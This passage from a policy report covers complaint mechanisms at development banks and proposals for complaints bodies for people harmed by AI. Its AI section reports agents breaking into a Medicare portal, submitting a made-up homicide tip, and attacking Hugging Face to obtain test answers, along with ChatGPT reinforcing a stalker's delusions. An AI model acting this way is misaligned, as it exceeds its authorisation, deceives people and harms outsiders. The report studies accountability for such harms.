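3. **Assessment.** CAO staff meet the family and the company, usually over about four months, to find out what each wants and whether they are willing to negotiate.
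4. **Mediation.** If both agree, a mediator helps them reach a settlement, such as a better field. The mediator doesn't decide who is right.
5. **Compliance review.** If either side refuses to negotiate, or the talks fail, the case can move to the CAO's compliance staff. They look for early signs of harm and of a related breach by the IFC before deciding whether to investigate.
6. **Action plan.** If the CAO finds a breach, IFC management writes a plan in response, after consulting the family and the company. The board decides whether to approve it.
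7. **Monitoring.** The CAO checks whether the promised actions happen and publishes what it finds.

The World Bank's own procedure differs in ways that affect a complainant's chances. The Inspection Panel's *Mandate and Procedures* describes the roles of the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service, which the Bank added in 2020 to offer mediation.

| | World Bank (Inspection Panel) | IFC and MIGA (CAO) |
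|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Two or more affected people | One or more affected people |
| Who authorises an investigation | The Bank's board, on the Panel's recommendation | The CAO, though management can ask the board to review the decision |
| When mediation is available | Once the board has approved an investigation | Before any compliance review |
| Who checks the action plan | Mostly Bank management; the Panel may verify some plans with the board's approval | The CAO |

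Both bodies judge whether the lender followed its own policies, not whether the company broke the law or the family got a fair deal. If IFC staff inspected the replacement fields carefully but the company deceived them, the CAO could find that the IFC had complied, even though the family would still have stony fields. A complaint can also fail because the policy doesn't cover the harm. The board overruled the CAO on Cambodian microfinance for this reason.

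Even when the CAO finds against the IFC, it can only recommend compensation, not order it. Complainants then depend on a plan written by the IFC management that the CAO has just criticised. One argument for this limit is that a body with power to award damages would need rules of evidence and a right of appeal, and complainants would probably need a lawyer to use it.

### What 2,270 complaints achieved

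Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) is the broadest study of what people get from these procedures. The organisation, which helps communities bring complaints, examined all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 mechanisms through 2022. Its researchers searched investigation reports, action plans and mediated agreements for commitments, which they defined as explicit promises by a bank or its client to correct, repair or prevent harm. They also held 45 interviews with community members and their advocates about 25 complaints.

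| | Led to a commitment | Led to a completed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| All closed complaints | 15% | 10% |
| Eligible complaints | 46% | 31% |

The two rows cover much the same successes, but their percentages differ because about two-thirds of complaints never passed the eligibility check. Out of every 300 closed complaints, roughly 98 were eligible, 45 led to a commitment and 30 led to a completed commitment. The 45 that led to a commitment are 15% of all closed complaints and 46% of eligible ones.

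The first row is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to complain. The second better shows how mechanisms handle the cases they accept, since some of the rejected complaints presumably concerned the wrong bank or the wrong kind of problem. But it also makes a mechanism look better than it is if it rejects good cases on technicalities, which Accountability Counsel suspects happens.

The label "completed" is generous, because a complaint counts towards the 10% if the bank or client fully completed at least one commitment (Tsutsui, 2025, *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms*). A complaint from a village that asked for land and received only a new complaints form would count as completed. The completion rate for individual commitments gives a better idea of what people received. The researchers traced 1,758 commitments and found that banks and clients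 had completed 900 of them, or 51%.

| Subject of the commitment | Made | Completed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the bank or client operates | 331 | 203 | 61% |
| Consultation and disclosure | 318 | 159 | 50% |
| Compensation | 115 | 53 | 46% |
| Livelihoods | 86 | 34 | 40% |

Banks and their clients made far more promises about their own procedures than about money, and they kept more of the procedural ones. New procedures don't replace lost income, but they may protect communities affected by later projects, which some complainants told researchers was one of their aims.

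The totals are approximate. One chapter reports 255 complaints with commitments among 1,796 closed ones, while an appendix reports 280 among 2,147, partly because the researchers left the European Investment Bank out of much of the analysis for lack of published results. The share of eligible complaints with a completed commitment is 31% in the summary but 43% in the same chapter, which counts complaints separately even if a mechanism later merged them. By either count, fewer than one in six closed complaints led to a commitment.

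The researchers could also see only what banks and mechanisms had published. They left out informal settlements, which matter because the Inspection Panel closes about as many complaints outside its formal process as within it. Some commitments were still in progress. Because of these limits, the study probably understates what complainants gained.

The interviews have the opposite bias. Accountability Counsel's *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?* looked for cases that seemed to have gone well, reached most of the communities through organisations that had helped them, and avoided interviewing people who might be retraumatised. Even so, people described retaliation, violence or threats in 21 of the 25 cases. One community leader fled Ecuador after a death threat.

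Complaint counts can't measure harm that was prevented. If a company pays a fair price for land because it fears a complaint, no complaint is filed. Accountability Console's *Beyond remedies* points out that communities use these mechanisms to prevent damage as well as to repair it. For example, families near Phnom Penh's airport complained to the CAO in 2013 and negotiated changes to a planned expansion that let them stay in their homes. Measuring deterrence would require comparing similar projects with and without a mechanism, which the study doesn't attempt.

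It also does not compare the results with what the same people would have got by going to court, protesting or doing nothing. Most interviewees said they would complain again, although the process had not fully repaired the harm. This may mean that they valued the mechanisms, or that they had no better option.

### Tata Mundra and *Jam v. IFC*

Fishing families on the coast of Gujarat took their complaints about a power station to both the CAO and the courts. In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million for the station, a coal-fired plant of about 4,000 MW at Mundra, built by a subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Power. In 2011 an association of fishworkers complained to the CAO that warm water from the plant's cooling system was driving away fish, that coal dust and ash were spoiling the catch as it dried, and that construction had cut off their access to the shore.

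The CAO reported in 2013 that the IFC had not made sure the company identified the fishing families as people the plant would affect and consulted them. Many of them live on the shore only during the fishing season, so a survey of permanent villages could easily miss them. IFC management disputed much of the report, and its response relied heavily on further studies. In 2017 the CAO found that the IFC had still not resolved important problems. The company later repaid its loan, and Accountability Counsel concludes that the IFC never fully addressed the harm.

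In 2015, a group of fishers and farmers, the fishworkers' association and a village council sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based. The case is named after Budha Ismail Jam, a fisherman. The plaintiffs accused the IFC of negligence and argued that its loan agreement contained promises made for their benefit, which they should be able to enforce.

The IFC replied that nobody could sue it. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity then, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them in American courts over some commercial activities. The courts had to decide whether the IFC still had the immunity governments had in 1945 or only the narrower immunity they have now.

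| Year | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Federal trial court | Dismissed the case because the IFC had complete immunity |
| 2017 | Appeals court | Agreed |
| 2019 | Supreme Court | Ruled 7–1 that the IFC has only the immunity foreign governments have today |
| 2020 | Federal trial court | Dismissed the case again because it was really about conduct in India |
| 2021 | Appeals court | Agreed |
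| 2022 | Supreme Court | Declined to hear a further appeal |

The fishers lost the case even though the Supreme Court agreed that IFC's immunity was not fixed at the level foreign governments had in 1945. The exception for commercial activity applies only if the lawsuit is based on conduct with a sufficient connection to the United States. The plaintiffs argued that IFC staff had approved and supervised the loan from Washington, but the courts held that the lawsuit was essentially based on how the company had built and run a power station in Gujarat.

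The IFC and its supporters had warned that lawsuits would use up development money and make the IFC avoid risky projects in poor countries. This is a serious concern, especially as American litigation is expensive, but it doesn't explain why people harmed by a project should bear the harm from the lender's mistakes. No court ever decided whether the IFC had made any. Because the IFC lends only in developing countries, most people harmed by its projects will face the same obstacle in American courts as the fishers did.

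### Who pays for the repairs

A loan agreement normally leaves the client to pay for any harm its project causes. But after a compliance review, the client can object that the mechanism investigated the bank, not the client. The client may also have run out of money, or have repaid the loan and no longer have a reason to listen to the bank. The bank usually hasn't set aside money to pay for the harm itself. Its lawyers also worry about admitting liability, and Accountability Counsel reports that they avoid terms such as "remedy" for that reason.

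The UN human rights office addressed this problem in 2022 in its report *Remedy in Development Finance*. It argued that a bank which contributes to harm should contribute to the remedy, and that banks should plan for remedy before a project starts, when they have the most influence over the client. It suggested several ways to have the money ready:

- a contingency fund in the project's budget or the bank's;
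- an escrow account, in which a third party holds the company's money until it meets agreed conditions;
- insurance against environmental and social harm;
- a performance bond or similar guarantee, which pays out if the company fails to do what it promised.

If the imaginary dam cost $300 million and the lender required 1% of that in escrow, there would be $3 million for the 400 families, or $7,500 each. That would pay for a lot of better soil. The escrow would also raise the cost of the dam slightly, and the company might treat the $3 million as the most it could owe. The lender could avoid that by stating in the contract that the company remains liable for any harm the account doesn't cover.

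The bank should pay something toward the damage when its own staff failed to check the project. The best objection is that a company may take fewer precautions if somebody else will cover the damage, which is a reason to use the company's money first and to let the bank recover what it spends.

The IFC has moved slowly on remedy. Outside reviewers appointed by its board recommended a framework in 2020, and the IFC published a draft in 2023. Critics objected that the draft didn't commit the IFC to paying when its own failures contributed to the harm. The final version was still unreleased in December 2024, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Missing in action* (2024). By October 2025 the World Bank Group was planning to include a new remedial action framework for the IFC in an overhaul of its complaints bodies, according to *World Bank pledges 'no regression' as it weighs accountability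 overhaul* (2025). In the Cambodian case in June 2026, the board still treated help for the borrowers as a special exception, and the plan it approved included no direct compensation.

### The merger of 2026

On 8 June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into a single mechanism. The World Bank (2026) said the new body would be simpler for complainants to use. It will report directly to the boards and handle compliance, mediation and advice. The Bank promised that the new rules would follow a principle of "non-regression", meaning they should not weaken existing protections. Until the new body is ready, the three old ones continue under their current policies, and the merger doesn't affect open cases.

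There are good reasons to merge the World Bank Group's complaint offices. A villager shouldn't have to know which part of the Group financed a road before complaining about it. Bank Information Center's *World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* argues that a single system with strong policies could make results more consistent. It cites Indigenous communities in Ecuador that complained to both the CAO and the Inter-American Development Bank's mechanism about investments in Pronaca, a food company, and had very different experiences. It also describes a road project in Bolivia where the Inspection Panel traced harm to management's failure to follow its own policies, yet the communities report that they have still received no redress. Merging the offices would not have fixed that, because the Panel had already identified the failure.

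In March, the World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) set out options for the merger. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel similarly said the draft showed that the existing bodies were generally working well, and asked whether combining them would improve outcomes (quoted in *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*).

The Bretton Woods Project objects mainly to how the boards made the decision. The boards published the task force's final report only after the vote, so outside groups couldn't check what had changed since the draft. They also approved the merger before anyone had written the new body's policy, which was still unwritten in July. Danny Bradlow, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, warned that the decision left it unclear whether the compliance unit would be truly independent of management.

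The promise of non-regression is hard to assess without the new policy's text, but one test is whether the policy keeps the stronger rule wherever the old bodies differ. The CAO can open an investigation without the board's approval, while the Inspection Panel can't. People harmed by IFC projects would lose a protection if the new policy applied the Panel's rule to everyone, and they would lose the CAO's monitoring if it left management to check its own action plans. Keeping the stronger rule in each case would better protect people harmed by the Bank's loans to governments.

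Confidence in the boards fell further two weeks after the merger vote, when they rejected the CAO's findings on Cambodia. In September, Amoako and a colleague wrote in TriplePundit that the World Bank Group had created its own accountability crisis (*At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"*, 2026).

The terms for the new body's leader protect independence fairly well. According to CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026), the boards appoint the director general for a single five-year term, and the World Bank Group can't employ that person afterwards. A director who can't be reappointed or promoted has less reason to please management. More than 50 civil society groups asked for a place on the selection committee, which CAO's policy had required when selecting its own head.

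On 6 November the South Korean government announced that Woochong Um had been given the job (Choi, 2026, *World Bank taps 2nd Korean vice president*). Um joined the Asian Development Bank in 1993 and was its managing director general from 2021 to 2024 (박, 2026, *세계은행 부총재에 엄우종 전 ADB사무총장…두 번째 한국인 선임*). Three decades at a development bank should help Um understand how loans go wrong and whom to press about them. But Um spent most of that career on the lending side, and the new job is to investigate the lender. The body's independence will depend partly on a policy that its supporters and critics have not yet seen.

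### Design features that go with better results

Mediation gives complainants more that they can use than compliance reviews do. Mediated agreements produced 50 of the 69 commitments to pay cash that Accountability Counsel counted, and nine of the 11 commitments on housing. Compliance reviews produced 169 of the 176 changes to banks' procedures. In Haiti, more than 400 families lost farmland to an industrial park financed by the Inter-American Development Bank. By 2025, after mediation, more than 50 of those families had received replacement land, and hundreds more people had received training or farming equipment.

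Some of this advantage probably arises because companies that agree to negotiate may already be willing to pay. Mediation also depends on both sides accepting its methods. In Georgia, one person affected by the Nenskra hydropower project told the researchers that the community settled disputes through honour and would not bargain over interests. Complainants therefore need the option of a compliance review instead, which also gives a reluctant company a reason to negotiate.

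Completion rates alone are a poor test of whether independent monitoring makes a difference, because the World Bank's figures come mostly from its own management and nobody independent has checked most of them. In Inspection Panel cases, 284 of 412 commitments (69%) were recorded as complete, compared with 277 of 553 (50%) for the CAO, which does its own monitoring. At the Olkaria geothermal project in Kenya, World Bank management reported that it had finished every action in its plan, but Maasai residents told researchers that 14 families had needed resettlement and there were only five additional houses.

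Better evidence for monitoring comes from people who saw its effects. About a quarter of the interviewees praised it for putting pressure on banks and companies, and one person affected by a motorway in Morocco said the client would have done nothing without it. Monitoring may be uncommon, or at least badly recorded. Accountability Console's *Charting the path of every single complaint* found 188 cases in which a mechanism had established non-compliance, but only 11 of them had data showing that anyone monitored the recommendations.

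Support from civil society organisations has the strongest statistical link with success. Only 13.5% of closed complaints had confirmed support, but these made up 42% of the complaints that led to commitments. Mechanisms accepted 26% of unsupported complaints and at least 65% of supported ones. Supported complaints also produced more commitments on average, about eight compared with five. The share of commitments completed was only slightly higher, at 53% compared with 48%, so support seems to help people get complaints accepted and negotiate commitments more than it helps them get those commitments completed.

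These groups may choose stronger cases, and Accountability Counsel has an interest in the finding because it provides such support. Still, many complainants learned of the mechanism only when an organisation told them about it, and others couldn't read its documents. At Shuakhevi, a hydropower project in Georgia, people who had complained eight years earlier didn't know that the mechanism had found in their favour. A bank could reduce this dependence by paying for translators and independent advisers whom the complainants choose.

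The lender's remaining influence over the company matters too. At Bujagali, a dam in Uganda, a strongly worded letter from the World Bank was enough to stop the company intimidating complainants. A lender loses this influence once it has no more money to withhold. In six of the 25 cases with interviews, people described a bank or company leaving early, with problems unresolved. In one of them, the Reventazón hydropower project in Costa Rica, the CAO judged the IFC's response unsatisfactory but closed its monitoring because the IFC no longer had an investment there.

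Accountability Counsel wants banks to agree on an exit plan with the community before leaving a project that has an open complaint. It also wants loan contracts to set higher penalties for clients that leave without repairing the harm. A bank can't easily stop a client from repaying early, but the contract can require the client to keep meeting some of its duties after the loan is repaid. If the Mundra contract had done this, the IFC could still have demanded a remedy for the fishers after the company repaid.

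## Complaints from people harmed by AI systems

The fishers at Mundra could at least take their complaint to the CAO. No frontier developer has an equivalent body. An outsider harmed by a model has to complain through channels that companies and governments created mostly for other purposes, and may not know a model was involved.

### A reporting form and a court order

AI developers let people report abuse online, usually without an account, and then decide for themselves what to do. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco for a woman suing under the name Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions and wrote dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he used to harass her. OpenAI's automated safety system had deactivated his account in August 2025, but an employee judged that a mistake and OpenAI restored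 it. Doe reported him to OpenAI on 13 November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to act, but did nothing.

Doe sued on 9 April 2026. Four days later a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account that day. That claim is hard to reconcile with a notice sent in November, but the order was temporary and didn't settle whose version was right. When Doe sued, she hadn't seen the logs and had to infer much of what ChatGPT had told the man from emails and reports he sent her.

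She also wanted protection for other people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she demanded a ban on generating diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable individuals.

Doe had advantages that most outsiders lack. She lived in the city where OpenAI has its headquarters, she knew who was harassing her, and he had told her he was using ChatGPT. The job applicant whose CV a model marked down has no such information. The shop owner who receives 300 strange orders for shoes can't tell whose agent placed them.

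Suing in European courts will soon become somewhat easier. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised product liability directive that treats software as a product. Under it, a patient injured by a faulty summary can claim compensation without proving negligence, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after that date. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help the job applicant or the shop owner, who lost only income.

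### Regulators and contact points

Several public bodies also take complaints, most of them for free. The table compares the main routes, including the Oversight Board, which Meta set up.

| Route | Who can use it | Against whom | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company form | Usually anyone | That company | Whatever the company decides |
| Court | Anyone with a legal claim | Developer, deployer or user | Binding orders, evidence, damages |
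| EU data protection authority | People whose personal data is at issue | Any organisation handling that data | Orders and fines |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone who suspects a breach | Mainly suppliers and deployers of AI systems | Possibly an investigation, but no compensation |
| OECD national contact point | People and groups with an interest in the matter | Multinational companies | Mediation or a public statement |
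| Oversight Board | Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Meta | A binding ruling on one post |

Data protection authorities have done the most for people who don't use the models. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a form that let Europeans, even non-users, object to the use of their data for training. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's authority that ChatGPT had falsely said he had murdered two of his children. But these authorities can act only where personal data is involved, so they couldn't help a shop owner over 300 orders for shoes that contain no personal data about the owner.

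Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has given people a right to complain to a national market surveillance authority, a body that polices product safety. The authority has to take the complaint into account but doesn't have to rule on it. People also have fewer grounds for complaint than lawmakers originally planned, because in 2026 EU lawmakers moved to postpone most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

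The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office enforces them. Only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain to the office about its developer. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the office, but the Act doesn't require them to tell the person who was harmed.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the definition mostly requires death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, which excludes nearly all the harm an AI agent might do to a shop.

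About 50 governments follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and each has a national contact point that hears complaints about breaches. Since 2023 the guidelines have explicitly covered the development and use of technology. A contact point can't compel a company to take part or hand over documents. In 2015 the British contact point found that Gamma International, which sold surveillance software, had fallen short of the guidelines on human rights, but it couldn't establish whether Bahrain had used the software against the activists in the case. The American contact point, the obvious place to bring a complaint about most frontier developers, doesn't rule on whether a company has breached the guidelines.

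### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the best precedent for a complaints body that a technology company pays for but doesn't control. It began taking cases in October 2020, funded by $130 million that Meta had put into an irrevocable trust. Meta added $150 million in 2022, but it can decline to add more.

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond to the Board's wider recommendations but can reject them. In 2023 the Board told Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but didn't suspend the accounts.

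The Board is willing to rule against Meta, which funds it. In 2022 it overturned Meta's original decision in about three-quarters of its cases. Its influence on Meta's policies is less secure. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech, and the Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure.

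The Board also can't award money, and it rules on posts rather than product design. An AI equivalent with the same powers could make a developer correct one false statement about a person, but it could only suggest changing the model that produced the statement.

### The Medicare portal

Three incidents from 2026 show how an outsider's complaint might go in practice. In each, the developer itself was running the agent, which affected an organisation that had no dealings with the developer.

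Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The Australian government added to the delay, as the agency's staff didn't notice the email until the following afternoon and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

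Services Australia would have standing to complain because the agent entered its portal. Patients probably wouldn't, since OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached their records. But a complaints body would need to be able to check OpenAI's finding.

A standard for judging OpenAI is harder to find. Laws against hacking generally require intent, and the agent's assignment was ordinary research. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email. The framework, which OpenAI labels voluntary, sets out how the company will disclose unintended behaviour by its models.

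A suitable remedy would be a full technical account, payment of the agency's investigation costs and a binding promise of faster notice. Australia had unusual means of pressing for these, whereas the owner of a small clinic's website would have had to use the form. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the prime minister publicly criticised the delay, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also raised it with Sam Altman.

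### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Anthropic had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip there, leaving the contact fields blank. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

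The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Without that notice, they would almost certainly never have found out.

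The police could complain, and on a generous view the victim's family could too. If the tip had described a real person closely enough for detectives to question them, that person would have had the best claim but would have been the least likely to learn why the police had come.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) supplies something like a standard by listing the submission of sensitive forms on real websites among the things Claude should not have done. Anthropic describes the cases as having had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair here. For a tip that went to spam, a correction to the record, an apology and a change to the tests would be enough, and money would be the wrong remedy. Anthropic has said it is modifying its training and has restricted some internet access during testing.

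The report doesn't name the affected organisations, partly because some asked Anthropic not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, people who rely on those organisations can't ask whether the incident affected them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face, a technology company, can investigate an intrusion and hire lawyers. The owners of the five datasets are closer to ordinary outsiders because they depend on Hugging Face to tell them what happened.

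This incident has come closest to a judgment. A coalition of 15 states has demanded information from OpenAI, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That wording is close to the foreseeable-harm test that would include the shop owner.

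California is using two written standards: OpenAI's own public statements about safety, which the state says were deceptive, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Florida had used similar law in June, when its Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman over harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and pointed to the reports it had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

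California also says in the lawsuit that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody, but outsiders can't check because they have no subpoena power.

Even if California wins, the outsiders may get little. The state is seeking court orders, the profits from the alleged violations, restitution and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count them very differently. Penalties go to public funds, not to the owners of the datasets. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, but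 the lawsuit creates no fund for people who have already paid to do so.

### The least an AI complaints body would need

Accountability Counsel's *Good Policy Paper* (2024), written with 11 other organisations, collects 69 of the strongest provisions from the rules of existing complaint mechanisms. It ranks preventing and repairing harm above improving the institution. The paper is mainly about lenders, so applying it to AI companies is an inference, as is the design that follows.

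**Published commitments** come first, because a reviewer needs something to measure conduct against. Developers already publish how their models should behave and how they manage catastrophic risk, but an outsider needs plainer promises, for example that agents in testing won't submit forms to the police. The review body should also be able to find that a company kept its promises but that the promises were inadequate. Accountability Counsel recommends this power for compliance reviews, and IFC management denied in the Cambodian case that the CAO had it.

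The body's investigators would need access to logs, the records of what a user asked and what the model or agent did. Developers would also have to keep these logs for more than six months. Anthropic missed one January incident in its first search and found it only in August.

A duty to notify would have made the most difference in Australia and Philadelphia. European data protection law requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by about 15 August, since it had recorded the incident by the 12th. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. Developers would also need a duty to search their logs regularly, because otherwise companies that monitored less would have fewer incidents to report.

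**Funding** should come from a trust or a fixed levy, so that management can't cut it after an unwelcome finding. A single body that developers fund together would be better than a separate one for each, because the shop owner doesn't know whose agent placed the orders. A shared body could ask every developer to check its logs for the shop's address and the date.

The same levy could pay for a remedy fund. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year would contribute $10 million at a rate of 0.1%, enough for 2,000 payments of $5,000. The fund could pay small claims quickly and recover the money from whichever developer or deployer was responsible. The fund would be far too small to cover a catastrophe, which needs insurance or a state guarantee.

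Protection from reprisal matters for people who complain about AI systems, though less for a shop owner than for villagers who face threats near a dam. Employees who pass on information can lose their jobs, and a business that depends on a developer's model can lose access to it. In 2025, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI said it was looking for links to Musk, while some recipients called the subpoenas intimidation. The body should let people complain anonymously and should publish any retaliation it finds.

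### Volume, secrecy, gaming and the courts

The most practical objection is that the body would receive far more complaints than it could investigate. The Oversight Board received nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and published 12 full decisions. Development banks' mechanisms have never faced complaints on this scale. An AI body would have to group similar complaints, send simple ones back to the company with a deadline, and investigate a few in depth. Most complainants would then get a form reply, though they might still benefit if an investigation led to a repair for everyone in their group. The body could also reduce the number of complaints by excluding customers, who at least have a contract and can leave.

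Companies will object that logs contain trade secrets, security weaknesses and other people's private conversations. Privacy deserves the most weight. The man in Doe's case may have told ChatGPT a great deal about his health, and his privacy matters regardless of what he did to her. The judge ordered OpenAI to give the logs to Doe's legal team. That order is a workable model for investigators, who could read the records in confidence and publish only their conclusions. A company could ask for a security flaw to stay secret until it is fixed.

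Some people would file false complaints. A competitor could use a model to write 10,000 plausible ones overnight. Logs are a good defence, because reviewers could usually check them to see whether the agent had visited the site at all. It would be harder to stop companies from gaming the system. A developer that expects to be held to its promises has a reason to promise less, and California's reliance on OpenAI's public statements may already be leading other developers to say little. Borrowers can't weaken their commitments this way under the Performance Standards, because the IFC writes the standards. Similarly, someone other than the developers would have to set the minimum content of their commitments.

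The last objection is that courts already handle these complaints, and with real authority. In Doe's case, a court did in four days what the company's own process apparently hadn't done in almost five months. But she had lawyers and lived in the right city, and few people will sue over a day's lost shoe sales. A complaints body would be useful mainly for harms too small or too distant for a lawsuit. It should follow PS1's rule that complaining to the company must not prevent anyone from going to court, and its findings could help people who sue.

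### The closest existing proposals

The *Good Policy Paper* is the closest model for a complaints procedure. It is meant to be useful beyond development banks, for example to the complaints bodies of certification schemes. Much of it would need little rewriting for AI complaints, but it can't supply the standards that a developer would have to meet.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, comes closest in law. It requires countries that join to ensure that people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects can complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest decisions made with the system. That would help the job applicant if their country had joined. However, the convention sets up no remedy fund, and it lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, including all the developers in the three incidents.

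OpenAI's reporting framework and the assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic address the lack of information. The assessors can see more than any outsider, but their job is to study the models. The shop owner can't ask them to look into 300 orders for shoes.

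## Who could enforce such standards on AI companies

A shared complaints body for AI would work only if somebody could make developers join it and carry out its decisions. A dam company accepts similar duties because it needs a lender's money. Frontier developers mostly raise money in other ways, so few lenders could bind them.

### How a loan binds a borrower

Suppose a bank agrees to lend the dam company $200 million. The company gets no money until it meets the contract's first conditions, such as a finished impact study, or the bank waives them. It then draws the loan in instalments during construction, and the bank can attach conditions to each one. For example, the bank might withhold the money for the reservoir gates until the 400 families have their replacement fields.

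The borrower's promises in the contract, called covenants, apply for the whole life of the loan. Under both the Equator Principles and IFC loans, a client that breaks a covenant first gets a chance to fix the breach. If the client misses the agreed deadline, the bank may choose to declare a default, which normally allows it to stop paying out the loan and demand repayment.

This power weakens as the bank pays out the loan. Once the company has drawn $160 million, the bank has only $40 million left to withhold. It could demand the $160 million back, but a half-built dam earns nothing, so the company probably couldn't pay and the bank would take a loss. The bank's power ends when the company repays the loan or the bank sells its share.

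### Which deals the Equator Principles cover

The Principles apply to five financial products, and only when the money supports a project at an identified location.

| Product | When the Principles apply |
|---|---|
| Project finance | The project costs at least $10 million |
| Advice on project finance | The same |
| Corporate loan for a project | The bank commits at least $50 million for at least two years, mostly for one project that the client controls |
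| Bridge loan of less than two years | The client plans to replace it with one of the loans above |
| Refinancing, or a loan to buy a project | The original loan followed the Principles, and the project is unfinished and largely unchanged |

The Equator Principles place lighter duties on banks for advice and bridge loans, where the bank mainly asks the client to confirm that it intends to comply later. They exclude leases, letters of credit, loans for general corporate purposes, and loans secured on equipment the borrower buys. In practice they apply mostly to project finance. Standard Chartered's *Equator Principles Reporting 2025* lists 70 project finance loans and 14 corporate loans that the bank closed under them that year.

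Of those 70 loans, 29 were in Designated Countries, the rich countries where national law is the minimum standard. Before 2020, banks could assume that those countries' laws were enough on several points. The law firm Milbank explains in *The New Equator Principles* (2020) that the current version of the Principles ended that assumption. A bank must now assess each project's risks and consider using the Performance Standards as guidance, as well as national law.

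National Law Review's *EP4 What's New and What's Next* attributes the change partly to the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the US, which signatories financed despite fears for sacred Native American burial grounds. When a project anywhere in the world meets PS7's conditions for requiring consent, the bank must now have an independent consultant check the consultation against PS7. But if it remains unclear whether the people consented, the bank can call this a "justified deviation" and lend anyway.

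The biggest American banks left the Equator Principles in 2024. BankTrack, a group that monitors banks, counted 126 signatories in June 2026, down from 138 (*Tracking the Equator Principles*, 2026).

### How companies pay for AI

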